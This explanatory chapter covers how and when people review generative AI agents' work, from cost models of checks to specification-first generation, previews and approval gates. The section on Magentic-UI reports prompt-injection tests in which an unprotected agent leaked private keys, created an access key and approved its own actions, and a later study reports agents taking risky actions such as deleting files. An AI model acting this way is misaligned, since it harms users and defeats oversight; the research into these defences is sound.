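In the time model, the worst outcome is that the agent has to redo its work. Redoing the work doesn't undo a publication, so the designer has to end the sequence at the finished file and treat publication as a separate decision.

A simple rule can illustrate that decision. Review pays on average if

*e* × *n* × *L* > *c*

where *e* is the probability of a serious error, *n* the probability that the reviewer notices it, *L* the loss that noticing it would prevent, and *c* the cost of the review. This resembles Horvitz's choice between asking and acting, except that the person asked may give the wrong answer.

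Suppose 2% of the museum's finished videos contain a serious error and the press officer notices 60% of such errors. A review takes her one minute, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. The threshold is an error cost of 0.50 / (0.02 × 0.60), or about $42. Reviewing 50 videos costs $25, and on average one of them contains a serious error, which she has a 60% chance of catching. The reviews aren't worth the time if that error would cost the museum $10, perhaps because a few people notice a misspelt name, but they are if it would cost $500 in refunds to visitors who came on the wrong day.

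These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on whose losses the museum counts. If *L* includes only refunds and staff time, the rule leaves out the photographer's losses, as the time model does. The rule also uses averages, so a small museum that couldn't survive a lawsuit might reasonably review its videos even when the calculation comes out slightly against review.

The same rule applies to reversible work that is expensive to repeat. Before an agent renders a video, it can show the press officer a storyboard, a set of sketches or still images of the planned shots. Suppose one storyboard in five contains a mistake that would make the render useless. If she again notices 60% of mistakes in a one-minute check, the threshold falls to $0.50 / (0.20 × 0.60), or about $4. Checking the storyboard saves money on average if a wasted render costs more than that.

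The time model leads to the same conclusion. If the render takes 20 minutes and the storyboard is right 80% of the time, unchecked storyboard mistakes will waste an average of five minutes of rendering per video. A reviewer who notices 60% of the mistakes would save three of those minutes. At one minute per storyboard, she would spend about 1.25 minutes per video, because she also has to check the replacements for storyboards she rejects. The finished video still needs its own review, since a correct storyboard can produce a bad render.

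Agent runs can also be expensive enough to make early checks worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in its best configuration on *OSWorld 2.0*. If an early mistake meant repeating a whole run at that price, the press officer's $0.50 check would save money on average if the chance of a mistake was above about 1.2%.

### Which assumptions fail for creative work

The model applies only when results are clearly correct or incorrect. Much of the museum's video can be judged this way, including whether the opening date is right and whether the museum has permission to use a photograph, but whether the music is too solemn is a matter of taste. Even in the study that led to the model, an agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was unclear whether that counted as an error.

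Benchmarks avoid some of this difficulty by turning judgements into lists of yes-or-no questions. When *OSWorld 2.0* uses an AI model to judge whether an edited image meets its requirements, for example, the model works through such a checklist. A press officer could check names, dates and credits this way, but she can't write a complete checklist for whether she will like the video.

The rule that verified work stays verified also fails for preferences. She may approve a storyboard, watch the finished video and decide that the third shot is dull. The agent did nothing wrong, and checking the storyboard more carefully might not have helped, because she only learned what she wanted by seeing the result. The model would therefore overestimate how much later work an early approval protects. But it also omits the benefit of what the agent learns from her comments. In the equation, a corrected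 step is as likely to fail the second time as it was the first, although Zhou and colleagues allow for updating the probabilities during a task.

Creative errors also don't always spread. A wrong date in the script will reach the narration and subtitles, and perhaps the thumbnail, so the model fits that case well. A flickering loom in one shot may affect nothing else, and the agent can regenerate that shot without repeating the later steps. In such cases, the model overestimates how much work must be redone when the error is found late, which leads to too many intermediate checks. Some users also fix small errors themselves. In two of the document tasks Zhou and colleagues observed, participants preferred to download the file and fix it by hand.

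The assumption that the reviewer sees the error is more worrying, because it makes checks look safer than they are. In 5 of the 40 trials that led to the model, participants failed to identify an error, even though the researchers had asked them to look for errors while thinking aloud. In three of these trials, they could tell that something was wrong but not where the error had started, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

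In the 12-step editing task, about 32% of results are fully correct. If a reviewer catches 60% of the faulty results and never rejects a correct one, only about 54% of the results she approves will be correct, but the model would count them all as correct. The model also assumes that everything before her last approval is sound, so if she has approved a faulty result, the next diagnosis would start after the fault.

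Finally, the model counts only time and treats all time alike. A minute the agent spends redoing its work counts as much as a minute of the user's attention, although the press officer could answer emails while she waits. In the two-step example at 50% reliability, checking each step is narrowly better, but it only ties if the agent's time counts half as much as hers. An interruption may also take more of her time than the seconds she spends on the check, since she has to stop what she was doing and find her place again afterwards.

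Completion time is also a poor measure of harm. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an agent could upload a software project as requested but publish a secret access key along with it. The work is finished and nothing needs redoing, so a model of completion time would count this as a success. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk to the time it takes to redo a step. These would be easy to include in the equation, but someone would have to convert harms such as a leaked key into seconds of the user's time.

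### What greater reliability changes

Under the time model, agents need fewer checks as they improve. In a simulated 16-step editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when 70% or fewer of the steps succeeded. The number of checks fell quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

It falls more slowly in long tasks. If an error is equally likely at any step, and on average occurs halfway between two checks, the best number of steps between checks is roughly

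√(2*c* / (*e* × (*d* + *r*)))

where *e* is the error rate per step and the other letters have the same meanings as in the two-step rule. This is only an approximation, and it works best when errors are rare. With the times from the simulated editing task (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to diagnose and 10 to redo), it gives a check about every 4 steps at 91% reliability and every 12 steps at 99%. Because of the square root, an agent with a hundredth of the errors still needs a tenth of the checks. If its users respond by giving it tasks ten times as long, they will be checking as often per task as before.

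A check that prevents a large loss can be worth keeping even after the agent improves. Suppose the rate of serious errors in the museum's videos falls from 2% to 0.2%. A $0.50 review is then worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $417, up from $42, so the museum could stop reviewing videos whose worst likely outcome is a few refunds. But if a video makes accusations about a living person and an error could cost $10,000, the $0.50 review saves about $12 on average. It would cost more than it saves only if fewer than about one video in 12,000 contained such an error.

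A reviewer may also stop looking closely as the agent becomes more reliable and she approves hundreds of good videos. If her chance of noticing an error fell from 60% to 20%, the threshold would rise again, to $1,250. This is a reason to remove routine checks that now cost more than they save, since they may use up attention she needs for the important ones.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The rule above doesn't quite support this, because any review of a sufficiently reliable agent would be a waste of time. But the museum could hardly establish that its agent was that reliable. After 100 videos without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate was below one in 12,000, the museum would need about 36,000 videos without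 a serious error, which would take almost a century at one video a day.

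## Reviewing a specification before anything is generated

At the start of a run, the agent can show the press officer only its interpretation of her request. Specification-first generation lets her correct that interpretation before the agent generates anything.

The process has five steps:

1. The agent turns the request into an explicit description. For the museum, "a video about the mill exhibition" becomes a named exhibition, a narration and a list of shots.
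2. It marks everything that it guessed.
3. It asks the requester about some of the guesses and shows her the rest.
4. She answers, edits or rejects, and the agent updates the description. An edit can open new gaps, so steps 2 to 4 may repeat.
5. Once she accepts the description, the agent generates the work from it.

Designers can easily leave out the second step. A common way to improve generated images is to have a language model expand a short prompt into a detailed one. But the expanded prompt mixes the model's guesses with the requester's instructions, and someone reading it quickly can't tell the two apart.

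### How a belief graph records guesses

*Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) works out these steps in detail for single images. Its prototypes, built at Google DeepMind, use a belief graph, a structured record of what the requested image may contain and how likely each item is. The name comes from older AI research, where a belief state is a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world. Here the world is the imaginary scene the user wants a picture of.

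The graph has three kinds of content:

- **Entities** are the things in the picture. Some appear in the request, some are merely likely, and some belong to the background, such as the style or the time of day. If a user asks for a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might include a fork with a probability of 35%.
- **Attributes** describe an entity. Each has a list of possible values with probabilities. For example, the breakfast's cuisine might be American with a probability of 9%, with Indian and Faroese among the alternatives.
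- **Relations** connect two entities, such as a fork and a table. They also have lists of possible values, such as "on" or "under".

Every item also has an importance score between 0 and 1, because some guesses change the picture more than others. The cuisine, for example, matters more than the type of wood.

A language model writes all of these numbers. It is instructed to give a probability of 100% to anything the user clearly asked for and 0% to anything the user excluded. The rest are its own estimates, so a 35% chance of a fork isn't based on a count of how often people want forks. The prototypes also use one set of importance scores for all users, which Hahn and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

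### Choosing a question and using the answer

The agent can't ask about every guess. In theory, the best question is the one whose answer would be expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty most, but this is expensive to calculate. One of the prototypes uses a shortcut. For each attribute, it calculates

*I*(entity) × *I*(attribute) × *P*(entity) × *H*(values)

where *I* is importance, *P* is the probability that the entity appears, and *H* is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible values. Entropy is zero if one value is certain and 1 bit if two values are equally likely. For a relation, the score is its importance times its probability times its entropy. The agent asks about the item with the highest score and offers the likeliest values as multiple-choice answers.

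With invented numbers, the museum's request might produce these scores:

| Uncertain item | Importance and presence | Possible values | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which exhibition | 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 | Next month's or last spring's, 50% each | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mood of the music | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 | Five moods, 20% each | 2.32 | 0.84 |
| Type of loom | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 | Two types, 50% each | 1.00 | 0.12 |

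The agent would sensibly ask about the exhibition first. But there are far more web pages about last spring's exhibition, so the language model might give it a probability of 95%. The entropy would then fall to 0.29 bits and the score to 0.29, so the agent would ask about the music instead. The formula measures only the model's uncertainty, so it can miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

This is a good reason to show the user the graph as well as ask questions. If the press officer sees "last spring's exhibition, 95%", she can correct it even though the agent never asked about it. Hahn and colleagues sketch an interface for this. Each entity has a card that labels it as requested or assumed, and the user changes an attribute by picking from a list with the most likely values first.

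After the user answers a question, a language model rewrites the question and answer as a single statement and merges it into the prompt. The agent then rebuilds the whole graph from the merged prompt, so one answer can settle several guesses. If the user says the dog is a Samoyed, for example, the dog should also be white in the new graph.

Rebuilding can also lose information, so the prototype that uses the formula has two safeguards. It fixes each answered item at 100% and sets its importance to zero. It also restores any answer missing from the new graph. These safeguards don't cover everything. In one test, the agent asked whether the picture should contain a cake, although the original request had mentioned one.

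### Do the questions improve the picture?

Hahn and colleagues compared three agents that chose questions in different ways. The first used the formula. The second had a language model write the question from the graph and the conversation. The third gave the language model only the conversation and some general principles, such as asking about the image's contents, layout and style.

Testing this with people would have been slow, so a language model played the user, answering the agent's questions from a detailed caption of a target image. The agent started with a short prompt and asked 15 questions, and an image generator then produced a picture from the final prompt. The table shows how well the pictures matched the detailed captions on VQAScore, an automated measure where higher is better. DesignBench is a set of 30 artistic scenes the researchers assembled for this test, and the other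 two datasets are existing collections of captioned images.

| Method | COCO-Captions | ImageInWords | DesignBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.298 | 0.371 | 0.353 |
| Formula | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.685 |
| Language model with the graph | 0.663 | 0.570 | 0.855 |
| Language model with principles only | 0.775 | 0.662 | 0.955 |

All three agents scored higher than the generator that asked no questions. The claim in the paper's abstract that the score at least doubled isn't quite right, because the best agent reached only 1.8 times the baseline on ImageInWords.

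The best agent ignored the belief graph when it chose its questions. The researchers examined the second agent's reasoning and found that it relied too heavily on the importance scores, which were sometimes wrong. These results support asking questions, but they don't show that an agent needs a belief graph to ask good ones. The graph may still be useful for the user to read and edit.

The human ratings are less impressive than the automated scores. For each target, raters saw four pictures, one from the generator without questions and three from the agents, and ranked them by how closely they matched the target. An agent's picture came first about 80% of the time, but random ranking would have put one first 75% of the time, because three of the four pictures came from agents.

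When the pictures were ranked on content, the one made without questions came first in 18.4% of cases on COCO-Captions, 21.5% on ImageInWords and 12.7% on DesignBench, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The agent with the best automated score came first in only 24.4% of the content rankings on ImageInWords. It had a much clearer advantage in aesthetics and style, where it came first in 36.5% to 63.5% of rankings, depending on the collection. The questions therefore helped, but less than the automated scores suggest, at least for content.

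The questions also take time to answer. The match between the picture and the caption stopped improving after about 10 questions. If each took 10 seconds, the user would spend about 100 seconds answering them, when she could generate and inspect an image in less time. Raters also found faults in up to 14% of the questions. The formula-based agent tended to ask questions that added no new information, while the other two asked some that were too long.

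No real users took part in these conversations, but Hahn and colleagues surveyed 143 regular users of image generators. Of these, 91% said that clarifying questions could help or were likely to help their work, including 31.5% who chose the weaker answer, "could help". 53% thought the graph of entities was likely or very likely to help. Respondents were judging illustrations of these features, so the survey measures interest rather than use.

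The simulated user also had an unrealistic advantage because it always had a finished picture to describe. A real press officer might have no idea what kind of music she wants.

### Outlines, scripts and shots

A graph of every object in every frame would be far too large for a person to review. Later systems for longer works use specifications that people already know how to read, such as outlines and scripts, and rely more on editing than on questions.

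AutoPage, described in *Human-Agent Collaborative Paper-to-Page Crafting* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), turns a scientific paper into a web page that presents the research. It extracts the paper's text and figures, plans an outline, writes the text of each section, and then chooses figures to match. Before the system lays out the page, authors can ask for changes in ordinary language, such as deleting or reordering sections. They can comment again on the finished layout. Both reviews are optional.

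Writing the text first lets a human reviewer read the claims before the layout distracts her. It also ties each picture to a particular statement. In the museum's video, the press officer could see that the agent had chosen a photograph of the mill floor to illustrate a sentence about the founder's childhood, and object to the choice.

AutoPage's tests show that planning helps even when nobody reviews the plan. Without the planning component, the pages' average layout score, given by an AI model on a five-point scale, fell from 2.15 to 1.80. A measure that rewards pages that are both accurate and concise fell from 1.744 to 1.523.

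In a separate test, people gave one round of feedback and the system regenerated the page. The layout score rose from 2.15 to 3.10, while scores for visual accuracy and aesthetics barely changed. This is a large gain for one round of feedback, but people were commenting on a page they could already see, so the result supports reviewing a draft and is only weak evidence about reviewing an outline. The judge's layout scores also agreed only moderately with those of human raters (a rank correlation of 0.36).

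Looking at a draft is reasonable for AutoPage because generating a page takes 6 to 15 minutes and costs $0.07 to $0.20, depending on the model. The calculations for expensive renders suggest that an early check is worth more when the work that follows costs more to repeat.

Video usually costs more, and its parts depend on each other. In the workflow that Fan and colleagues describe, scripts and shot specifications set out the story and the visual requirements, and reusable assets such as a character's reference picture guide several shots at once. Repairing one shot can also make it inconsistent with the shots around it, so it makes sense to review the shared items first. If the museum's agent has the wrong portrait of the founder, correcting it before generation can prevent the error in every shot that uses it.

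A project with many revisions also needs a record of which specification produced which result. In the framework Fan and colleagues propose, the software around the agent stores specifications, plans and files along with their versions. The press officer could then return to an earlier version and try something else without losing the first attempt.

### A specification for the museum's video

An abridged specification for the museum might look like this, with all details invented:

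| Shot | Picture | Narration | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–15 s) | Mill floor, 1931 | "Isaac Strachan opened the town's cotton mill in 1847." | Date and photograph from a local history site. **No permission found for the photograph.** |
| 2 (15–30 s) | Generated picture of a power loom | "Within ten years, it employed six hundred people." | Number from the exhibition catalogue. **Type of loom guessed.** |
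| 3 (30–45 s) | Three objects from the catalogue | "Our new exhibition tells their story." | Museum's own photographs. |
| 4 (45–60 s) | Title card with dates | "It opens on 14 November, and entry is free." | Date from the museum's website. **Free entry guessed from last spring's exhibition.** |

*Voice: synthetic, female, calm (guessed). Music: solo piano (guessed). Destination: the museum's public account.*

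The press officer can read this in about a minute. The marked items show her the missing permission and the guess that entry is free, which would be an embarrassing error if the museum charges £8.

The specification can also help her catch the wrong year, although the agent didn't mark it as a guess, because it found 1847 on a website and treated it as a fact. The last column shows that the date, unlike the number of employees, comes from a local history site, which may prompt her to open the catalogue and find 1874. Without the source, she would notice the error only if she remembered the right date or happened to doubt the one given.

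The founder's name is a different problem. "Strachan" is spelt correctly in the table, but many people with that name pronounce it "Strawn", and a synthetic voice may well say "Stratchan". The press officer can't catch this by reading the script, however carefully. She could add a pronunciation note if she thought of it, but the voice generator might not follow it, so she would still have to listen to the audio.

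The loom falls between these two cases. She can replace "power loom" with the exact model from the catalogue, so the type of loom is no longer a guess, but the generator may still draw it incorrectly.

People can fail to check text even when checking is easy. In a small study of a creative tool called DeckFlow, 6 of the 12 pieces of text that participants chose as their final output ended mid-sentence because the model had reached its length limit. Anyone who read to the end would have seen the fault. The participants were students doing short exercises with nothing at stake, so a press officer would probably do better.

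### People often find out what they want by looking

The main objection to specification-first generation is that people have to decide too early. The press officer may accept "solo piano" because she has no opinion about it, then hear it and realize that it makes the exhibition seem mournful.

*DeckFlow* (Croisdale, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large canvas on which the user writes a goal and the system splits it into labelled parts, such as style, subject and lighting. If the goal leaves something out, the system can leave that part empty instead of guessing. In the paper's example, a woman who wants a Chinese landscape for her dining room sees an empty slot for "natural features" and realises that she would like water and mountains.

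The system then generates nine images from three versions of the prompt, one deliberately looser than the others. The user can change any part, give the system an image she likes as an example, or group several images and ask the system to describe what they have in common. This last feature can supply words that the user lacks. One participant had to copy a picture of some birds, and the system used the images generated so far to identify them as zebra finches.

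Croisdale and colleagues had 16 students use both DeckFlow and a chat interface with the same image model. The students preferred DeckFlow for open-ended tasks, such as making a picture for their dining room, but had no clear favourite for copying a given picture. In a second study with seven students, one said of a disappointing image that "it helps me know what I want, because I know what I don't want".

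A variety of images could also get in the way, as one student found when she was trying to copy a picture and was looking for something very specific. Alternatives can help a requester form a preference if she doesn't have one, but they are mostly a distraction if she already has a right answer in mind.

The evidence is limited because all the participants were aged 18 to 25 and came from a computer science and engineering mailing list, and each task in the first study lasted about 10 minutes. DeckFlow also differed from the chat interface in several ways, so the students may have liked getting nine pictures at a time more than splitting up the specification.

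The objection is convincing for matters of taste but much weaker for facts and permissions. The press officer doesn't need to watch a video to learn when the mill opened, and she shouldn't need to see the 1931 photograph on screen before asking who owns it. An agent could ask her to settle the facts in writing and leave the choice of music until she has heard some examples.

### Cheap previews and repeated revision

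A preview lets the requester see or hear part of the result before the agent generates all of it. It should take as little work as possible to make while still showing what she is unsure about. For the museum, the agent could generate just the founder's name in the chosen voice. She could listen to it in two seconds and catch the mispronunciation "Stratchan" before the agent makes the full recording. The agent could also play ten seconds of three pieces of music. Still pictures could be enough for choosing photographs, but she would need a rough cut with the right timing to judge whether the video feels rushed.

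Film-makers have long used rough previews to make decisions before production gets expensive. *Hybrid Cinematography* (Tran, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to a new kind of generative tool that shows a recorded scene from a different camera path. If the new path includes something the original camera didn't record, the model has to invent it. A crew may only discover this after leaving the set, when they can no longer film what is missing.

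Their system builds a rough three-dimensional copy of the recorded scene and compares it with the camera path that the film-maker wants. It looks for three kinds of missing information:

- **Coverage:** the camera never recorded a surface from a suitable angle, such as the back of a chair.
- **Resolution:** the camera recorded the surface, but in too little detail for the planned close-up.
- **Performance:** the camera didn't record the actor from a suitable angle at that exact moment. Footage from another moment doesn't solve this, because the actor was doing something else.

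The system can also calculate every path between the recorded one and the desired one. If *C*₀ is the recorded camera position at a given time and *C*₁ the desired one, an intermediate position is roughly

*C*(λ) = (1 − λ) × *C*₀ + λ × *C*₁

where λ runs from 0 to 1. (The real system also blends the camera's direction and focal length.) The film-maker moves a slider to change λ and sees how much the model would have to invent at each setting. Each check takes milliseconds and doesn't require the generative model. The film-maker can then choose a more modest camera move, record more footage, change the timing, or accept the invention.

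Tran and colleagues' preview has an advantage over the belief graph because it compares the plan with what the camera recorded and reports "unknown" if it can't tell. The belief graph relies on a language model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and the model can be confidently wrong. The preview does not predict how convincing the invented parts will look.

Seven experienced film-makers tried the system. They used the preview to revise camera moves and decide what to film again, and reported less pressure to get a perfect take. They still had to judge whether a safer camera move would weaken the shot, and whether a plausible invention would make a real performance less authentic. A study this small is better evidence of how film-makers use such a preview than of how much time or money it saves.

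A similar check would be useful for the 1931 photograph. If the first frame shows the whole picture and the agent plans to pan sideways by half its width, half of the last frame will lie outside the photograph, and the model will have to invent that part of the mill. The press officer might accept this for a fantasy film, but probably not for a museum. Zooming in on a worker's face runs into the resolution problem, and a model that sharpens the face may replace it with that of a person who never existed.

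Previews also make it easier to treat acceptance as provisional. The press officer might accept the facts, listen to the voice, change two sentences and then accept the new script. The agent has to work out which earlier decisions her changes affect. A different piece of music doesn't affect the permission to use the photograph, but a longer sentence may need a longer shot. If the agent sent the whole specification back to her after every small change, she would soon stop reading it.

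### When the output departs from the specification

An accepted specification is a description, and many different videos fit the same description. Fan and colleagues write a video generator as a probability distribution,

**x** ~ *p*(**x** | **c**, *z*)

where **x** is the video, **c** is the set of conditions that the generator receives, such as text and reference images, and *z* is random variation. Accepting a specification settles part of **c**. It says nothing about *z*, so two runs from the same specification can show different looms. It also leaves out everything that nobody thought to specify, such as the number of fingers on the weaver's hand.

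The conditions can change after approval. Fan and colleagues note that an agent may construct, split up or revise them over several attempts. This often helps, as when the generator keeps drawing the loom badly and the agent tries a simpler prompt. But the simpler prompt may drop the model name that the press officer added, and the agent would no longer be working from what she accepted. To prevent this, the system could keep the accepted version unchanged and ask her again before altering a fact, a person, a source or the destination, while leaving the agent free to reword prompts that don't affect these items.

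Information can also be lost when a system converts pictures or sounds into text. Three participants in the second DeckFlow study compared this to Google Translate or the game of telephone, because the system described their images in text before using them. If a press officer supplies a recording of the correct pronunciation, the voice generator might receive only a written description of it.

Hahn and colleagues measured part of this gap. Raters compared about 1,500 pictures with the conversations that had produced them. For all three agents, they judged more than 96% to be either very close or fairly close with some differences. This is encouraging, but "some differences" could include the wrong loom. The risk also grows with the number of shots. If each of the museum's four shots independently had a 4% chance of being less than fairly close, the chance of at least one such shot in the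 video would be about 15%. The true figure for video could be higher, since motion and sound can also be wrong.

The accepted specification can serve as a checklist for finding such failures. In another experiment, Hahn and colleagues generated 10 images for each of 30 detailed prompts and turned five of the agent's questions and answers into yes-or-no questions about the picture. An AI model answered these for each image, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring image for each prompt. The selected images had an average similarity to the target of 0.784, compared with 0.764 for all the images, so the checklist helped only slightly.

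Automatic checks of the finished result seem to matter more for layout. When Ma and colleagues switched off AutoPage's check of the rendered page, the layout score fell from 2.15 to 1.65, a larger drop than when they removed the planning component. The check looks for problems such as oversized images and clashing colours, which don't exist until the system has built the page.

For the museum, the agent could show the finished video next to the accepted specification and list any differences, such as a missing credit or a shot that runs too long. The press officer could look at those first. She would still need to watch the whole video with the sound on, because the list would include only the differences that the agent's checks detected.

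## Approving single actions while the agent works

An accepted specification describes the video but doesn't control what the agent does with its tools. Even if the press officer has approved every line of the script, the agent can still upload the file to the council's account. To prevent this, a designer can add an approval gate. When the agent proposes an action, such as clicking "Post", the gate either lets it through or holds it until a person answers. If the person refuses, the agent has to find another way or give up.

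Since confirming every action takes too long, the designer needs a way to sort the actions that need consent from those that don't.

### How Magentic-UI sorts actions

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with the editable plan, has one of the best-documented approval gates. Once the user accepts the plan, the lead agent hands each step to a specialised agent that controls a web browser, writes and runs code, or handles files. If the plan stops working, the lead agent writes a new one and asks the user to approve it.

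Accepting the plan doesn't settle each action. A step such as "post the video" may involve a dozen clicks, and Mozannar and colleagues often found that an agent did more within a step than its description suggested. Every proposed action therefore also passes through what they call an action guard. The developers label each type of action in advance as never, maybe or always irreversible, and the label determines what happens next:

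- **A scroll** is never irreversible. The guard lets it through without consulting anyone.
- **A file upload** is always irreversible. The guard shows the user the proposed action, and she approves or rejects it.
- **A button click** is maybe irreversible, because a click can open a menu or complete a purchase. The guard sends the proposed click and the history of the run to a language model that acts as a judge. If the judge answers "yes", the user has to approve the click. If it answers "no", the click goes ahead.

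Under its instructions, the judge should require approval for any action that might affect someone's safety or security, be hard to undo, affect privacy or important data, or affect other people. Submitting a form, sending an email and making a purchase all need approval, while moving the focus from one part of a page to another doesn't. If the judge is unsure, it should require approval.

These labels don't quite fit the museum's video. On many platforms, the upload only creates a private draft, and a later click on "Post" publishes it. The guard would always stop at the upload, but it would stop at publication only if the judge required approval. The judge probably would, since posting is much like submitting a form, but a fixed rule would be safer. A developer who knew the platform could define "publish" as a separate action and label it always irreversible.

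The instructions are also unclear about files. One example requires approval for code that creates files the user hasn't approved, while another exempts creating or opening files. An agent that makes videos creates files constantly, so a strict judge could send the press officer dozens of pointless approval requests.

Users can also list the websites that the browsing agent may visit freely. The agent has to ask before visiting any other site, giving the exact address, the page title and its reason. The list wouldn't keep the museum's video off the council's account if both accounts are on the same platform. Magentic-UI's separate browser would help more. It doesn't have the user's saved logins, so the agent could post only from an account that somebody had logged into in that browser.

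### Help with the task

Mozannar and colleagues first tested whether a little human involvement makes the agent more successful. They used 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions with short, fixed answers that may require browsing, reading files or running code. Language models simulated the users, commenting on the agent's plan, helping when it asked, and giving an answer themselves if it didn't produce one. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and the tests took place in April and May 2025.

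| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – |
| o4-mini, a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o with a human-written plan for each task | 51.9% | 10% |

An increase from 30.3% to 51.9% is large for so few requests, but some of it may come from answers the simulated user supplied. The user with the human-written plan gave the final answer in 18% of tasks, and that plan often contained the correct answer. The researchers adjusted the user's instructions to keep it from giving answers away, and it gave them away in only 6% of the tasks that the agent finished itself. This safeguard doesn't apply to tasks where the user answered in the agent's place.

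The results support involving people in planning and letting the agent ask for help. They aren't evidence that having people approve actions prevents harm, because the simulated users weren't meant to judge risky actions and a wrong answer to a GAIA question has no effect on anyone.

### Protection against harm

For a separate set of tests, Mozannar and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios designed to get Magentic-UI to do something dangerous. Some were direct requests, such as to read a private key (a file that works like a password). Others used fake browser updates or sign-up pages that required sensitive information. Half were prompt injections, in which a file or web page contains instructions meant for the agent.

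None of the attacks succeeded against the default version. The published outcomes fall into these groups:

| What happened | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| The agent proposed a new plan and waited for approval | 15 |
| The agent ignored the malicious content or left the site | 4 |
| The agent asked to read a private file, which was out of its reach anyway | 3 |
| The agent revealed its system settings, which contained no secrets | 1 |
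| A block on the web address stopped the agent | 1 |

In 18 of the 24 scenarios, the agent stopped to ask a person. The researchers counted this as a success, but whether it prevents harm depends on the person's answer. For most of the 15 new plans, they don't say whether the agent had dropped the attacker's instruction or was proposing to follow it. Someone who approves nearly every request could have let some of these attacks continue.

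The user's answer to the approval request didn't matter for the three private files because Magentic-UI runs its agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to the files it needs, and the private files weren't in it. The sandbox would have protected even a user who approved the request without reading it, which an approval prompt can't do.

The researchers also tested a development version with the protections disabled. GPT-4o still resisted the fake pop-ups and similar tricks, but by varying the wording of a prompt injection, the researchers got the agent to leak private keys, create a permanent access key for a GitHub account and search email for one-time login codes. They also got it to log into its own web interface and approve its own actions, so an approval gate is only useful if the agent can't operate it.

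This comparison is good evidence that the protections matter as a whole. It can't show how much the action guard contributes, because the researchers didn't disable the guard, the sandbox and the separate browser one at a time. The scenarios also don't cover ordinary mistakes, such as an agent posting the right video from the wrong account. In that case the agent isn't under attack, and nothing on the page would look suspicious to it.

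Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested. Four wanted an option besides approving and rejecting.

### Editing the item instead of answering yes or no

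A third option, editing the proposal, would be useful when the proposal is nearly right. Suppose the agent asks to publish a caption that misspells the founder's name. With a yes-or-no prompt, the press officer can only publish the error or reject the caption, explain the problem and wait for another request. Correcting the name herself would be quicker.

Zhuang, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *AgentClick*, describe a tool that lets users approve single actions while an agent works. It works with agents normally run in a text terminal, such as Claude Code and OpenClaw. When the agent reaches a consequential step, it submits its proposal to a small server and waits. The server shows the proposal on a web page, where the user can approve it, edit it, delete parts or ask for a rewrite of one paragraph. The agent then continues with the user's changes.

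The reviewer sees different material for each type of item. For an email, she sees the original message and the full draft reply, with separate controls for each paragraph. For a plan, she sees every step before the first one starts, and can change, reorder or remove steps. For code, she sees the proposed command, an explanation, the affected files and the exact changes, and can approve only some of the changes. In a terminal, the same material may be mixed with the agent's reasoning and tool logs, followed by a question.

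In one of the paper's examples, Claude Code was planning to train an image classifier and prompted the user in the terminal to choose a software framework, without showing the later steps. AgentClick showed the user the whole plan, and the user added two instructions that a yes-or-no prompt would not have allowed, including one to save the model every 10 rounds of training.

AgentClick can also save the reason for an edit and apply it to later work. After a user asked for emoji and a lighter tone in one email, the agent wrote the next reply in the same style. This saves the user from repeating corrections, but the agent can also apply a preference where it doesn't fit. The press officer may want a cheerful tone for a children's workshop but not for a post about deaths at the mill. AgentClick lets her inspect and edit what the agent has stored, although she would have to think to do so.

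The interfaces that Zhuang and colleagues describe cover text, code, plans and records of the agent's work, but not images, audio or video. The press officer could therefore use AgentClick to fix the caption, but not the mispronounced name in the narration.

A bigger concern is that AgentClick's pause depends on the agent following written instructions on when and how to submit work for review. This makes the tool easy to add to different agents, since their code doesn't have to change, but an agent could lose the instructions during a long run, just as it can lose "draft, do not send". Magentic-UI's guard is part of the program that carries out the actions, so it still applies if the agent loses its instructions.

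We have little evidence so far about how well people review with AgentClick. Zhuang and colleagues demonstrate it in three walkthroughs, including one where a user edits and approves an email from a phone, but they present these as illustrations, not a controlled study. Being able to edit a draft may encourage people to read it, but a hurried user can still confirm a well-presented draft without reading it.

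### Do agents know when to ask?

Both tools rely on a language model to recognise that an action is consequential, Magentic-UI for its middle group and AgentClick for every proposal. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, studied how well models do this. They started with simulated tasks in which agents had done something risky, such as deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether the files were important. They selected 328 of these cases and turned each one into three tests:

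- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short, general description of the situation and says whether the action is risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the detailed record of what the agent did and says whether it is risky.
- **Execution:** the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action. It passes if another model gives its next actions the highest safety score.

The nine models tested passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests, 78% of the identification tests on average, and only 13% of the execution tests. The table shows four of the models, and its last two columns show two attempts to improve their behaviour.

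| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions | Execution with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

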